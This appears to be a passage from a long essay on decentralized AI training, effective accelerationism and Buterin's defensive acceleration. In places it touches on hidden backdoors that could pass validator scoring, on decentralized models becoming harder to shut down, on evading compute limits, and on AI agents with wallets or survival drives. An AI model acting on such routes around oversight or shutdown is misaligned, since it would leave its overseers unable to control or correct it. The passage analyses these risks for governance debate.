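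In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used a related method on Bittensor. Each participant trained for about 20 minutes and then sent only the largest changes, one in every 64. The participant saved the rest and added them to the next round. Each change sent took 2 bits for its size and 12 for its position, so the message was 146 times smaller than if every change had been sent at 32 bits. Exchanging the results took 70 seconds, so the chips were busy about 94.5% of the time.

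Anonymous participants might send useless work or copy each other, so a validator scored their contributions. It measured the model's error on a small sample of text before and after adding a participant's changes. It also assigned each participant specific text to train on. If the changes improved the model more on other text than on the assigned text, the participant had probably copied them and received a negative score. The system scaled every contribution to a typical size so that nobody could dominate the average with huge changes.

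This suits Bittensor better than judging a chatbot, because a model's error on a text is a number that validators can check. But a lower average error does not prove that a contribution is harmless. A change could improve the model on nearly everything and still teach it to misbehave when a particular rare phrase appears.

Covenant-72B was open to anyone who had at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Cruz estimates in *Orion-100B* that renting eight of them costs about $50 an hour, and argues that almost no one can join on such terms. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run.

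Splitting a model across computers lets people with cheaper machines take part. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) divided a model of 8.6 billion parameters into seven stages. Each computer held one stage, processed its input and passed the result to the next stage. Most of the 330 contributed computers used consumer graphics chips, and computers joined or left well over a thousand times in 40 days. The system was still 63% as efficient as a datacentre. Pluralis, the company behind it, had earlier trained a slightly smaller model with more than 1,700 consumer chips.

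Pluralis wants a model's contributors to own it together and charge for its use, which is possible only if nobody can take a full copy. In Agora, no contributor held the whole model. But Pluralis ran the program that decided which computers could join and the service that saved training progress, so it was much better placed than any contributor to assemble the whole model.

### The distance from the frontier

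Covenant-72B used more computing than any other internet training run listed here. The computing figures for Consilience, Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B are based on the usual assumption of six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one).

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants |
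| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | Anyone with eight B200 chips |
| Pluralis-8B (Agora) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10²² | Consumer chips, through a gatekeeper |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | The developers' own rented machines |

Orion-100B has the most parameters, but it was trained on only a thousandth as much text as Covenant-72B. Its developers ran it on 48 chips in five American datacentres and stopped after two days because of the cost. They wanted to test the method, not produce a useful model. 0G's *DiLoCoX 107B decentralized AI training* advertises a method for training models with 107 billion parameters, but concedes that 0G's product is a framework, while Covenant-72B is a finished model.

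Covenant-72B performs about as well as Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 67.1% to Llama 2's 65.6%, after training on roughly half as much text. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who has followed these projects for years, pointed out in *ImportAI 449* in March 2026 that the run used about 160 chips, whereas leading models need tens or hundreds of thousands. In an earlier issue, he predicted a run of 70 to 100 billion parameters by December 2025, and Covenant's team announced theirs only about three months after that date.

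In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousand times less computing than leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B did not close the gap. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), it used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, which is within the range Epoch AI had already given for earlier runs. The later Agora and Orion runs used less.

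The scale of AI training over the internet had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. Epoch AI calculated that the networks would catch up in about five and a half years if both rates continued. It thought frontier-scale training over the internet was technically possible, but that the networks were unlikely to gather enough chips this decade.

The estimate depends on how many people would join. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could have trained a model on the scale of GPT-4 in 100 days. Bitcoin's miners own about $30 billion of equipment. Their machines cannot train AI, but the same money spent on AI chips would pay for a run about 150 times larger than Folding@home's. That is a good argument for paying contributors in cryptocurrency, although Bitcoin had a head start of more than a decade.

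Large companies may also spread training over distant sites, because no single place can supply enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a training run across a dozen sites. The technology would be similar, but one company would own all of it, so control would not be shared.

### A quarrel over who runs Bittensor

Covenant AI, which led the training of Covenant-72B, left Bittensor on 9 April 2026, a month after publishing the model. Its founder, Sam Dare, called the network "decentralization theatre", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Three people held the keys for approving changes to Bittensor's software, and Dare alleged that its co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled all three. He also accused Steeves of cutting off new coins to Covenant's subnets and selling tokens to put pressure on the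 company. Bittensor's token, TAO, lost 15% of its value within two hours.

Steeves denied it the next day. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that he said he had no power to suspend the payments. He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's subnets because the subnets were not running, and that the tokens he sold were worth less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He wrote that he had no privilege "beyond what normal TAO holders have". He did not respond to the accusation that he controlled the three keys.

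The two accounts of the payments conflict less than they seem to. Under the system Bittensor adopted in 2025, trading in a subnet's token affects how many new coins the subnet receives. A rich holder can therefore reduce a team's income by selling that token, without breaking any rule or using special powers. Wealth has this effect in ordinary markets too, but Bittensor had promised its builders that no single party would control the network.

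Steeves rebuilt Covenant's former subnet as a contest called Teutonic. According to TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live*, validators test each new model on 10,000 samples, and the maker of the model with the lowest error collects all the miners' pay until another model beats it. Steeves promised a model with a trillion parameters, but Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I*, which came out of the contest, has 10 billion. Competitors train their own models, so the contest does not pool their computers as Covenant's run did.

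### Whether many owners make AI safer

Supporters argue that a company or government with sole control of the most powerful AI could use it to control everyone else. With a shared system, they say, many owners would have to agree before anyone could misuse it. MIT Media Lab's *Decentralized AI perspective* adds the engineering argument that spreading out control reduces the chance of one compromised part starting a catastrophe.

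This is a sound argument against a single corrupt owner, but it holds only if the network can compete. If a company's model has had a thousand times as much training, the owners of a weaker one cannot do much to restrain it. Supporters can rightly answer that an independent alternative is still useful to people whom the company cuts off, but that is a much smaller benefit than preventing tyranny.

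Shared ownership also does little to prevent accidents. Yudkowsky, who had planned in 1999 to have thousands of volunteers build an AI, later told Hibbard that the danger lay in getting its goals wrong. If nobody knows how to control a machine, having ten thousand owners doesn't make it easier. More people might notice a fault, as they do with open-source software, but someone would still have to be able to act on it.

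*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that such systems would be harder to detect and shut down. A model divided like Agora's stops if everyone who holds one of its stages refuses to run it, but this becomes less likely as more people hold each stage, because each stage needs only one willing holder. Suppose each of the seven stages has 10 holders, and each holder independently has a 90% chance of refusing to run a dangerous model. The chance that all the holders of at least one stage refuse is about 95%. With 40 holders per stage, it falls to about 10%, even though each holder is just as likely to refuse.

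Defenders can reply that a switch for stopping a dangerous model could also be used to silence a government's critics. They can also point out that today's networks can be stopped, since Pluralis can refuse to admit computers to Agora and Bittensor's three keyholders can change its software. But the two replies can't both defend the same network, because a gatekeeper who can stop a dangerous model can also exclude people it dislikes. Closing the network would no longer stop Covenant-72B, because its makers published the whole model and existing copies would remain.

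Critics also fear that decentralized training would weaken limits on computing power. Governments can monitor large datacentres far more easily than scattered machines, and a worldwide pause on AI hardware like the one Vitalik Buterin has proposed would also have to cover most of the chips. Some builders welcome this. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) presents decentralized training as a direct attack on the computing bottleneck. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that, if the methods keep improving, regulators could within a decade become unable to detect the largest training runs.

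Rahman works for Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. He concludes that determined developers could evade the limits governments have set or considered, but that registering AI chips and rewarding whistleblowers would make this much harder. The register would have to cover private owners as well as big companies, a requirement many cypherpunks would have hated.

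For now, decentralized training adds little to the models people can already get. Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone can download, took about 80 times as much computing to train as Covenant-72B. A government worried about dangerous models in private hands would have to deal with companies that publish their models before it turned to volunteers. That could change if companies stopped publishing, or if the networks kept growing at the rate Epoch AI measured. The networks could then train models that no company would release, and an AI agent with its own wallet might pay for some of the work.

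The best-supported criticism is that tokens put control back into a few hands. A small number of wallets held most of the stake, three people approved Bittensor's upgrades, and stolen keys were enough to create tokens for several of the Alliance's projects. The best reply is that people can leave. Covenant AI announced that it would continue its work elsewhere, and its model remains free to download, whereas engineers who leave an AI company normally cannot take the model with them. But anyone who had bought TAO because of Covenant's work could leave only by selling after the price had fallen.

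## Effective accelerationism, 2022 to 2026

Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc, is a movement of technologists and investors who want to develop AI and other technology as fast as possible, with little or no restriction. Its founders distrust central planning as much as the extropians did, but they base that distrust on physics. They also argue that rules on AI would concentrate power, an argument that does not depend on the physics.

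### From a joke to a movement

The name "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, came out of Twitter's live audio rooms in 2022. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of one such conversation, two founders recalled talking to a handful of people at three or four in the morning and making fun of effective altruism. That movement tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money, and it has paid for much of the research on AI risk. A participant called Zesty changed "effective altruism" to "effective accelerationism". A user called Beff Jezos announced the idea in May 2022, and according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, several people asked in reply what e/acc was.

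Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google. He chose the name so that anyone trying to identify him would look at Amazon. Forbes identified him in late 2023, and he gave his account on Upstream's *Beff Jezos on doxxing, e/acc, and why crypto will save AI* (2023). By then he had founded Extropic, which designs chips for AI.

His co-founder, who writes as bayeslord, was reacting to a 2019 paper in which Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if someone invented a cheap and easy way to destroy civilization. Bostrom concluded that preventing its use would take very thorough surveillance and much stronger global government. Bayeslord read this as a recommendation for a "global panopticon", and feared that people who wanted to restrict AI were becoming rich enough to get one. Bostrom's argument applied only if such an invention appeared, but bayeslord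 was right that it led towards a singleton.

### The argument from physics

Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) wrote up the doctrine that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Put in order, their argument goes like this:

1. When energy flows through matter, the matter tends to settle into arrangements that capture more of the energy and turn it into waste heat. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation.
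2. Living things do this very well, and their offspring capture still more energy. Evolution is therefore a special case of the same process.
3. Intelligence is a faster kind of adaptation, because an animal that can predict where food will be does not have to wait for natural selection.
4. People combine into companies and states, which compete for resources. Markets move resources to the organizations that use them best, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
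5. A population adapts faster when its members differ more.
6. Regulators reduce those differences. They see only part of the economy, and even with total surveillance they would need a model simple enough for a human to understand.
7. People should therefore let the market adapt by itself, and help it go faster.

The opening step relies on a result from physics about how likely a process is to run backwards. If a process produces entropy Δ*S*, its reverse is less likely by a factor of about e^(Δ*S*/*k*), where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* illustrates this with a pool table, where friction turns the energy of a shot into heat. At room temperature, the spontaneous reverse of a one-joule shot is less likely than the shot itself by a factor of roughly 1 followed by a hundred billion billion zeros.

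This explains why a change that gives off a lot of heat is hard to undo. It does not show that the universe "exponentially favors" whatever gives off the most heat, as the founders wrote, because a process also has to start. A log would release a lot of energy if it burned, but it can lie in a shed for decades without catching fire.

The step about differences comes from the British statistician Ronald Fisher, who proved that natural selection raises a population's average fitness in proportion to the variance in fitness. Suppose half the firms in an industry grow by 10% a year and the rest do not grow. Average growth is 5% in the first year and 5.24% in the next, because the growing firms are now a larger part of the industry. If half grow by 20% and half shrink by 10%, the average also starts at 5% but rises to 7.14%. Both the variance and the rise in average growth are nine times as large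 as in the first case.

The arithmetic is a good argument for letting firms try different things, but only if each firm bears its own losses. If a failure destroys the whole industry, selection can't improve it because no firms are left.

### From what happens to what ought to happen

Even if the universe favoured civilizations that use more energy, that alone would give nobody a reason to help. Verdon and bayeslord wrote that e/acc follows the "will of the universe". A reader replied below their post with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that it is the will of the universe that her body return its nutrients to the soil. David Hume pointed out in 1739 that statements of fact cannot establish what people ought to do without a premise that contains a value.

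Verdon has given several answers, most fully in Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a July 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu. One is his slogan "accelerate or die", by which he means that cultures that reject growth will shrink and lose influence, so the values that survive will be those that favour growth. But even if he is correct about which values will survive, that does not show that they are right.

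He also argues that pleasure and pain are only rough signals of whether an organism will survive. He would rather measure survival itself, through the energy a civilization captures and uses to maintain itself and grow. His yardstick is the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by their energy use. This makes progress measurable, but energy use may not be what matters.

The best defence of effective accelerationism starts from values people already have, rather than deriving values from physics. Nearly everyone wants something to last. For it to last, somebody has to survive to look after it, and survival takes energy and knowledge. Verdon gives the example of an asteroid, which only a technologically advanced civilization could deflect.

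The appeal to survival gives people a reason to accelerate only if what they care about survives. Verdon acknowledged this difficulty in the Manifold interview, saying that a species that stays the same eventually dies out, but one that changes very fast loses its connection with what it was. The Kardashev scale ranks civilizations by the energy they use, which does not show how much of their past they have kept. A society of machines that had forgotten humanity entirely could therefore rank higher than one that looked after people well.

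### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen, who runs the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) with Ben Horowitz, told the founders in 2023 that he was an "un-ironic accelerationist". He thought the main problem since the 1970s had been too little change, because people who don't expect growth fight over what already exists. He set out these beliefs that October in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), which lists Beff Jezos and bayeslord first among its "patron saints", ahead of Adam Smith and Hayek.

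His economics is mostly Hayek's. He writes that the people closest to the buyer have the information and that the centre "knows nothing". He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors keep only about 2% of the value they create, and concludes that innovation in a market is a kind of philanthropy.

The manifesto is less convincing about jobs. Andreessen says comparative advantage guarantees high employment however far technology advances. This is David Ricardo's point that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from other people. Ricardo showed that people would still have something worth trading, but not that they could live on what they earned from it. Hanson's copied lawyers are a counterexample, since clients will not pay a human more than a copy charges for the same work.

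Andreessen also writes that people will die if AI is slowed, and that preventing AI that would have saved them is "a form of murder". Yudkowsky made the same argument in 2000 against any delay in building the Sysop. About 60 million of the world's a little over 8 billion people die each year. Even on the very generous assumption that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would save more lives in expectation than it lost if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. The argument therefore depends on how dangerous AI is, which Andreessen does not estimate. He lists "existential risk" among the names of a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology.

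Andreessen calls techno-optimism a material philosophy, not a political one, yet his manifesto lists statism, central planning and the precautionary principle among its enemies. The day after it appeared, Meyer (2023) rejected the distinction in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*.

### The argument about power

The political case against regulation is roughly that anyone who wants to stop dangerous AI has to stop everybody who might build it, because whoever continues, such as Singapore in Hsu's example, will gain an enormous advantage. On this view, an authority able to do this would have to cover the whole planet, down to what Verdon called "every person in a basement", and suppress whole branches of knowledge. That much power would attract people who want to abuse it. Verdon thinks Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is a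 good person, but says that someone worse could take over the company and everything it had built.

May had made a similar argument about the control needed to ban encryption, and den Otter had asked who would monitor the Sysop. Verdon's alternative is to keep capabilities roughly equal. He thinks the greatest danger is a large gap in capability between one company or country and the rest. He wants open-source AI, personal systems that people own, and a right to computing power modelled on the American right to bear arms. He saw Anthropic's dispute with the US government as support for his view. By his account, the government used Anthropic's model for warfare against the company's wishes, and Anthropic's other customers then lost access to it. He said this would have mattered less if OpenAI and xAI had had equally capable models.

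This is a serious argument against a world authority over AI, but it applies much less to narrower rules, such as a duty to report accidents. Verdon has moved towards accepting this. In the Manifold interview he said he had once wanted no centralization but now thought a balance was important. He reasoned that since little information reaches the top, only a little control should come back down, as when the American central bank sets one interest rate and leaves the rest to companies. He might accept some regulation of AI on those terms, though he thought none was best for now.

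His two aims also conflict. The faster AI advances, the more a lead of a few months matters, so acceleration makes it harder to keep rivals equal unless the leader's methods spread just as quickly. Open-source releases can help spread those methods, but only if companies publish their best models.

### Extinction and the machines that come next

Verdon gives several reasons not to fear extinction. He says people who expected an AI to improve itself overnight did not understand the physical limits on computing. He also thinks they attribute human greed and aggression to machines that have no such history. He told Hsu that the systems of 2026 start up, read some notes, do a task and shut down, with little or no interest in surviving. He accepts that this could change, and Automaton's developer was already trying to change it.

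Verdon also thinks that people obsessed with AI disaster make it more likely. This would be an example of "hyperstition", a word from Nick Land's circle for a fiction that helps to make itself true. He points out that companies looking for dangerous abilities train models that have them. There is some truth in his view, because early warnings about superintelligence helped persuade ambitious people to build it. But engineers have to imagine accidents to prevent them, and ignoring a hidden fault in a machine would not make the machine safe.

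The founders are not worried about what might replace humanity. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* they write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and that intelligence will have to move to other materials to reach the stars. They compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the sun goes round the earth. Moravec had taken much the same view.

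Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* that competition might produce a dazzling civilization with nobody conscious in it. The founders answer that unconscious "zombie" minds would lose to conscious ones. They offer no evidence for this, and chess programs beat every human without any sign of consciousness.

In 2026 Verdon put more weight on coexistence. He expected some people to edit their genes, some to merge with machines and some machines to go their own way, and he hoped humans and AI would be partners. Andreessen does not accept succession at all. In the movement's most famous text, he writes that people will always be the masters of technology and that "All the machines work for us," but the movement's founders do not think anyone can guarantee that future.

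### Hayek, Land and venture capital

Both of the movement's main texts draw on Hayek. The founders add to his point about scattered knowledge by arguing that an economy is also chaotic, so small errors in a planner's forecast grow. But Hayek thought that markets serve people within a framework of law, and he did not see them as an organism whose growth is good in itself.

That idea is much closer to the thinking of Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. Land described capitalism and machine intelligence as a single process escaping human control, and wanted it to go faster. In his essay "Meltdown", he wrote, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." Ecstatic Integration describes his accelerationism as a nihilist version of extropianism. He later moved to China and took up neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement whose leading writer,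 Curtis Yarvin, wants states to be run like companies.

Land also wrote about Bitcoin in *Crypto-Current*, which appeared online in 2018. He compared Bitcoin to Immanuel Kant's philosophy because both remove an authority that claims to judge a system from outside, which in Bitcoin's case is the bank. Szabo had valued removing the bank because it protected people from institutions, while Land was more interested in money that could work without human judgement. He also treated the order in which the blockchain places payments as a kind of artificial time.

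Verdon told Manifold that he was "Landian" in that he regards capitalism as equivalent to an AI algorithm. Andreessen borrowed Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" but reversed its meaning, calling the machine perhaps "the most pro-human thing there is".

Investors have reasons to like this philosophy. Mother Jones notes that a16z has invested in dozens of AI companies, and that Verdon called giving to charity a waste compared with investing in start-ups. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* calls both e/acc and effective altruism a thin philosophical veneer on the industry's old impulses. Accelerationists reply that the companies asking for regulation would also benefit from it, since an expensive licence would keep out small competitors. These motives are a reason to check both sides' arguments carefully, but they don't prove the arguments wrong.

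Venture capital also helps explain why the movement likes variance so much. A fund that puts $1 million into each of 20 start-ups makes a large profit if 19 fail and the last one returns $60 million. It cannot lose more than it invested, so it should prefer companies with a small chance of enormous success. Verdon thinks San Francisco's start-ups show that whole societies should work this way.

### Objections from safety and from liberty

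People who worry about AI safety answer that a society differs from a fund because everyone would share in the worst outcome. Hsu presented their position to Verdon, saying they would accept as much variance as possible if the chance of catastrophe stayed very low. Verdon replied that nobody can make that trade, because regulators who cut off extreme events would also cut off breakthroughs. His objection is fair against a clumsy ban, but it does not show that dangerous experiments can never be separated from valuable ones. Biologists already handle the smallpox virus under rules that do not restrict most of medicine.

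In The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, the host raised a narrower objection to a policy agenda that a16z presents as a defence of small companies. He worried about firms that secretly use AI to speed up their own AI research, and that run new models internally without the checks they apply to public releases. He thought this could cause irreversible harm, which only prevention can address. Horowitz had given the firm's general answer in 2024, when he compared early regulation to outlawing cars because somebody might build one that goes 500 miles an hour. He preferred to regulate problems once they start to happen. That approach worked for cars because crashes happen one at a time and people could learn from each one.

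Libertarians can justify restricting a dangerous technology on their own principles. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people may forbid conduct that puts others at serious risk, if they compensate those whom the ban disadvantages. Hsu said he could not remember meeting a strict free-market libertarian who feared AI. But Yudkowsky, whose early posts were openly libertarian, has called since 2023 for an international halt to advanced AI. Accelerationists reply that enforcing a halt would certainly require coercion, while the danger is speculative. This disagreement, like the one between More and Bostrom in 1997, is about probabilities.

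Others object to the claim that progress is inevitable. *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile*, a Techdirt essay that Andrew Pam reposted in May 2025, argues that the movement puts a technological imperative above human dignity. On this view, telling people to accelerate or die does not offer them a choice. Verdon answers that nobody can stop progress, but people can decide how much needless suffering happens along the way. He also believes that e/acc changed American policy for the better. If so, the pace of technology depends partly on politics, and voters may reasonably ask for a different pace.

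The movement has some support among older libertarians. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, Giulio Prisco called himself a radical libertarian at heart and wrote that he had found no reason to refuse the e/acc label.

### The movement in 2026

Verdon told Manifold, "We won, right? At least for now," though he thought the trend might be reversing. He still debates in public, and in April he met Vitalik Buterin for a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). He counts Garry Tan, head of the start-up programme Y Combinator, as a prominent supporter, and sees e/acc ideas in Elon Musk's plans for computing in space. RealClearBooks' *Superhuman Fantasies* (2026) finds that the movement has gained support among both Silicon Valley technologists and the new right.

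Effective accelerationism reached government most clearly through Andreessen and Horowitz, who backed Donald Trump in July 2024. They had dined with him shortly before, and said they had confirmed the AI policy in the Republican platform, which promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. Trump repealed the order in January 2025. That August, a16z published a discussion of how talk in Washington had shifted from a pause to winning the AI race.

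It is harder to say how much of this was due to e/acc as a philosophy. Horowitz said Trump told him and Andreessen that AI was "very scary" but that America had to win because otherwise China would. That argument for national strength could just as easily justify state control. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) argued in June that Trump was now shutting AI down, and that the two investors had wanted access and power all along. It notes that they were offended when Biden would not meet them, and that Andreessen sat for years on the board of Meta, a very large company. The investors could answer that they had also sought meetings with Democrats and had chosen the candidate who listened, but access to one politician is a poor safeguard for people who fear concentrated power.

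E/acc's language has spread further than its doctrine. Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*, reported that in September 2026 an X account linked to the Department of War posted that the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country". The post opposes effective altruism, e/acc's original target, but on behalf of the military.

At a16z the campaign has turned to the idea of an AI pause. The firm reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* on 1 January 2026, and one of its partners, Eddy Lazzarin, later recorded an episode called "The Case Against an AI Pause". The firm's wider case against restrictions has several parts:

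- **AI is mathematics.** Horowitz, Diamandis and colleagues (2026), in *Ben Horowitz*, a February podcast, discussed his telling a Biden official that regulating AI means regulating math.
- **Existing law may be enough.** In an episode with the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, a16z suggests that current laws may already cover many of the risks that people attribute to AI.
- **Only added risk counts.** The firm's partners ask what a model lets people do that they could not already do with a search engine or a textbook.
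- **Openness speeds up innovation.** Restrictions on publishing models would slow American companies while Chinese ones continued.

The point about mathematics proves little by itself, because a pause would restrict companies' use of large datacentres, not calculations on paper. Existing law punishes fraud or negligence after the event, which would be no help after a disaster that killed everyone. The question about added risk is the most useful of the four because it can be tested for each model, though testing has to continue because the answer can change with each new one.

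Verdon's own objection is that a pause would not hold. He told Manifold that even if America and China agreed to one, they would secretly keep developing AI because it is too valuable. He rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons, which in his view only destroy, whereas intelligence can also defend against its own misuse. AI's usefulness does give governments more reason to cheat. Their chances of escaping detection depend on how easily inspectors can find the computers, and the largest training runs of 2026 still needed datacentres that are very hard to hide.

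## Defensive acceleration, 2023 to 2026

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, believes that a superintelligence could kill everyone, but he does not trust any one company or government to prevent it. He therefore proposes defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up the technologies that help people protect themselves, so that they depend less on a powerful protector.

Buterin proposed defensive acceleration in *My techno-optimism* (2023), a month after Andreessen's manifesto. He agreed with Andreessen that delaying technology does great harm. Better food, sanitation and medicine raised life expectancy so much over the past century that both world wars appear only as dips in the charts he cited. But he cared about the direction of technology as well as its speed. He described accelerationists as seeing danger behind them and utopia ahead, while he saw "dangers behind, but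 multiple paths forward ahead". Some of those paths were bad, and he did not expect companies to find the good ones just by maximizing profit.

People from both camps had commented on his draft, including Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen's firm. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) wrote in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* two days later that the result combined ideas people often consider in tension.

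### Why he treats AI as a special case

Most inventions give people a new tool, but Buterin thought AI might produce a new kind of mind that overtakes the human one. He could name few precedents besides humans surpassing monkeys and the origin of life. A nuclear war or an engineered plague might kill most people, but some would probably survive to rebuild. A hostile superintelligence could hunt down the survivors, and Buterin warned that even Mars might not be safe. He cited a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers put the chance of AI causing human extinction at about 5 to 10%.

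Buterin was also uneasy about the futures in which humanity survives. In Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, friendly superintelligent machines run a very comfortable civilization, and he thought the humans in it were little more than pets.

Another danger comes from human rulers. The Chinese saying "the sky is high and the emperor is far away" means that distance protects people from the government, and Buterin feared that AI would take away this protection. Dictators have always depended on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. If machines handled surveillance and fighting, a dictator would need far fewer people to cooperate. Giving a single authority control of superintelligence for safety would therefore remove one of the oldest limits on that authority's power.

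Buterin asked his followers whether, if a technology was too dangerous to be available to everyone, they would rather let one body monopolize it or delay it by ten years. He polled them on three platforms and named three possible monopolists, and a large majority preferred the delay every time. His followers don't represent the public, but their preference for delay is striking because many of them owe their careers to fast-moving technology.

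### Defence instead of a protector

The theory behind d/acc is about geography as much as computers. In a 2024 interview summarized in *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration*, Buterin contrasted island powers with the peoples of the Mongolian steppe. An island is hard to invade, so its people can safely trade, tolerate foreigners and value freedom. On open grassland anyone can attack anyone, and the choice is to "conquer or be conquered". He often uses Switzerland as another example of a place that is easy to defend, because of its mountains.

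When attack is easy, people cannot protect themselves, so they look for someone strong enough to protect them, and that protector has to watch and disarm everybody else. Yudkowsky assumed in 2000 that attack beats defence, and the Sysop followed almost directly from that assumption. Buterin accepts the reasoning but thinks engineers can make the assumption false. He sorts the technologies that might do this into four groups.

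| Defence | Against | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical | War and the collapse of supplies | Local food and energy production, satellite internet |
| Biological | Natural and engineered diseases | Air filters, wastewater testing, open-source vaccines |
| Cyber | Hacking, theft and spying | Encryption, blockchains, zero-knowledge proofs |
| Information | Deception and manipulation | Community Notes, prediction markets |

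A zero-knowledge proof lets people show that a statement is true, for example that they are over 18, without revealing anything else about themselves. Community Notes, X's system for adding corrections to posts, publishes a correction only if readers who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful, so no editor has to decide what is true. Buterin separates cyber defence from information defence because reasonable people agree that someone who steals a password is an attacker, but often disagree about who is spreading lies.

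In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, a translated edition of his essay "d/acc: one year later", Buterin (2025) imagines an outbreak in 2042. Betting markets give a 60% chance of at least 10,000 cases. Owners of pocket air testers download an update that recognizes the virus, and laboratories prepare to publish instructions for making a vaccine in any modern clinic. About 60% of people wear masks when their testers warn them and stay at home if they are infected. These precautions, together with air filters already running indoors, end the outbreak within two months without a mandatory lockdown.

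He explained the name by removing one part of the idea at a time:

- **Speed and decentralization without defence** is where he puts many supporters of e/acc and decentralized AI. They make a dictatorship less likely but leave everyone open to attack, so somebody may offer protection and never give up the job.
- **Speed and defence without decentralization** leads to something like the monitoring tag that Bostrom imagined everyone wearing. Buterin objected that the centre is often where the danger starts. He thought government-funded research might have caused the COVID-19 pandemic, and he blamed the World Health Organization for denying for years that the virus spread through the air.
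- **Defence and decentralization without speed** gives up the benefits of growth, and whoever cheats most gets ahead. He allowed that restraint can work for a while, as it has so far with the spread of nuclear weapons.

D/acc works best against external threats that people can recognize. It has less to offer if people willingly let an AI make their decisions because its advice is usually better than their own judgement, since no one is attacking them. Buterin proposes keeping AI as a tool for now and later connecting it more closely to people, eventually through devices that read signals from the brain, until superintelligence is a partnership of humans and machines. That would keep people involved, but they would have little control if the machine did nearly all the thinking.

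### Liability and the soft pause

AI safety researchers told Buterin that his plan was too slow. They argued that if general AI was three years away and superintelligence three years after that, defenses such as air filters and better software would not be ready in time, and somebody would also have to slow the dangerous work. He conceded in 2025 that his first essay had offered nothing specific on this, and he suggested two measures.

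Buterin's milder proposal is legal liability, which he preferred to rules such as California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. That threshold soon became outdated, as the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong model for a reported $6 million and newer models used more of their computing for answering questions than for training. Hibbard's limit on operations per second had gone out of date in much the same way. Liability doesn't depend on how engineers build a model, because the courts look at the harm it did.

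Buterin would place much of the liability on users. He hoped this would lead them to choose software that closely follows its owner's intentions, which he compared to a mechanical suit for the mind, over agents that pursue their own goals. Because users may be anonymous or too poor to pay for a disaster, he would also hold companies that develop or provide AI liable. He also suggested making the owners of hacked equipment partly liable for what an AI does with it, which would give them a reason to secure it.

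Liability is weakest against the largest harms. A company worth $10 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay for at most 1% of it, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Buterin considered the armed forces the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, but liability does not cover them because governments usually exempt them from safety laws.

If liability was not enough, he would support a "soft pause". ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc"* (2025) reports its scale, a cut of 90 to 99% in the world's available computing power. The original essay gives the length as one to two years and sketches a mechanism:

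1. Manufacturers put a secure chip in industrial AI hardware, but not in consumer computers.
2. The hardware keeps running only if it receives three digital signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one of the three must have no military ties.
3. The signatures are the same for every machine, so the three bodies cannot approve one datacentre without approving them all.
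4. In an emergency a body stops signing, and within a week the hardware shuts down.

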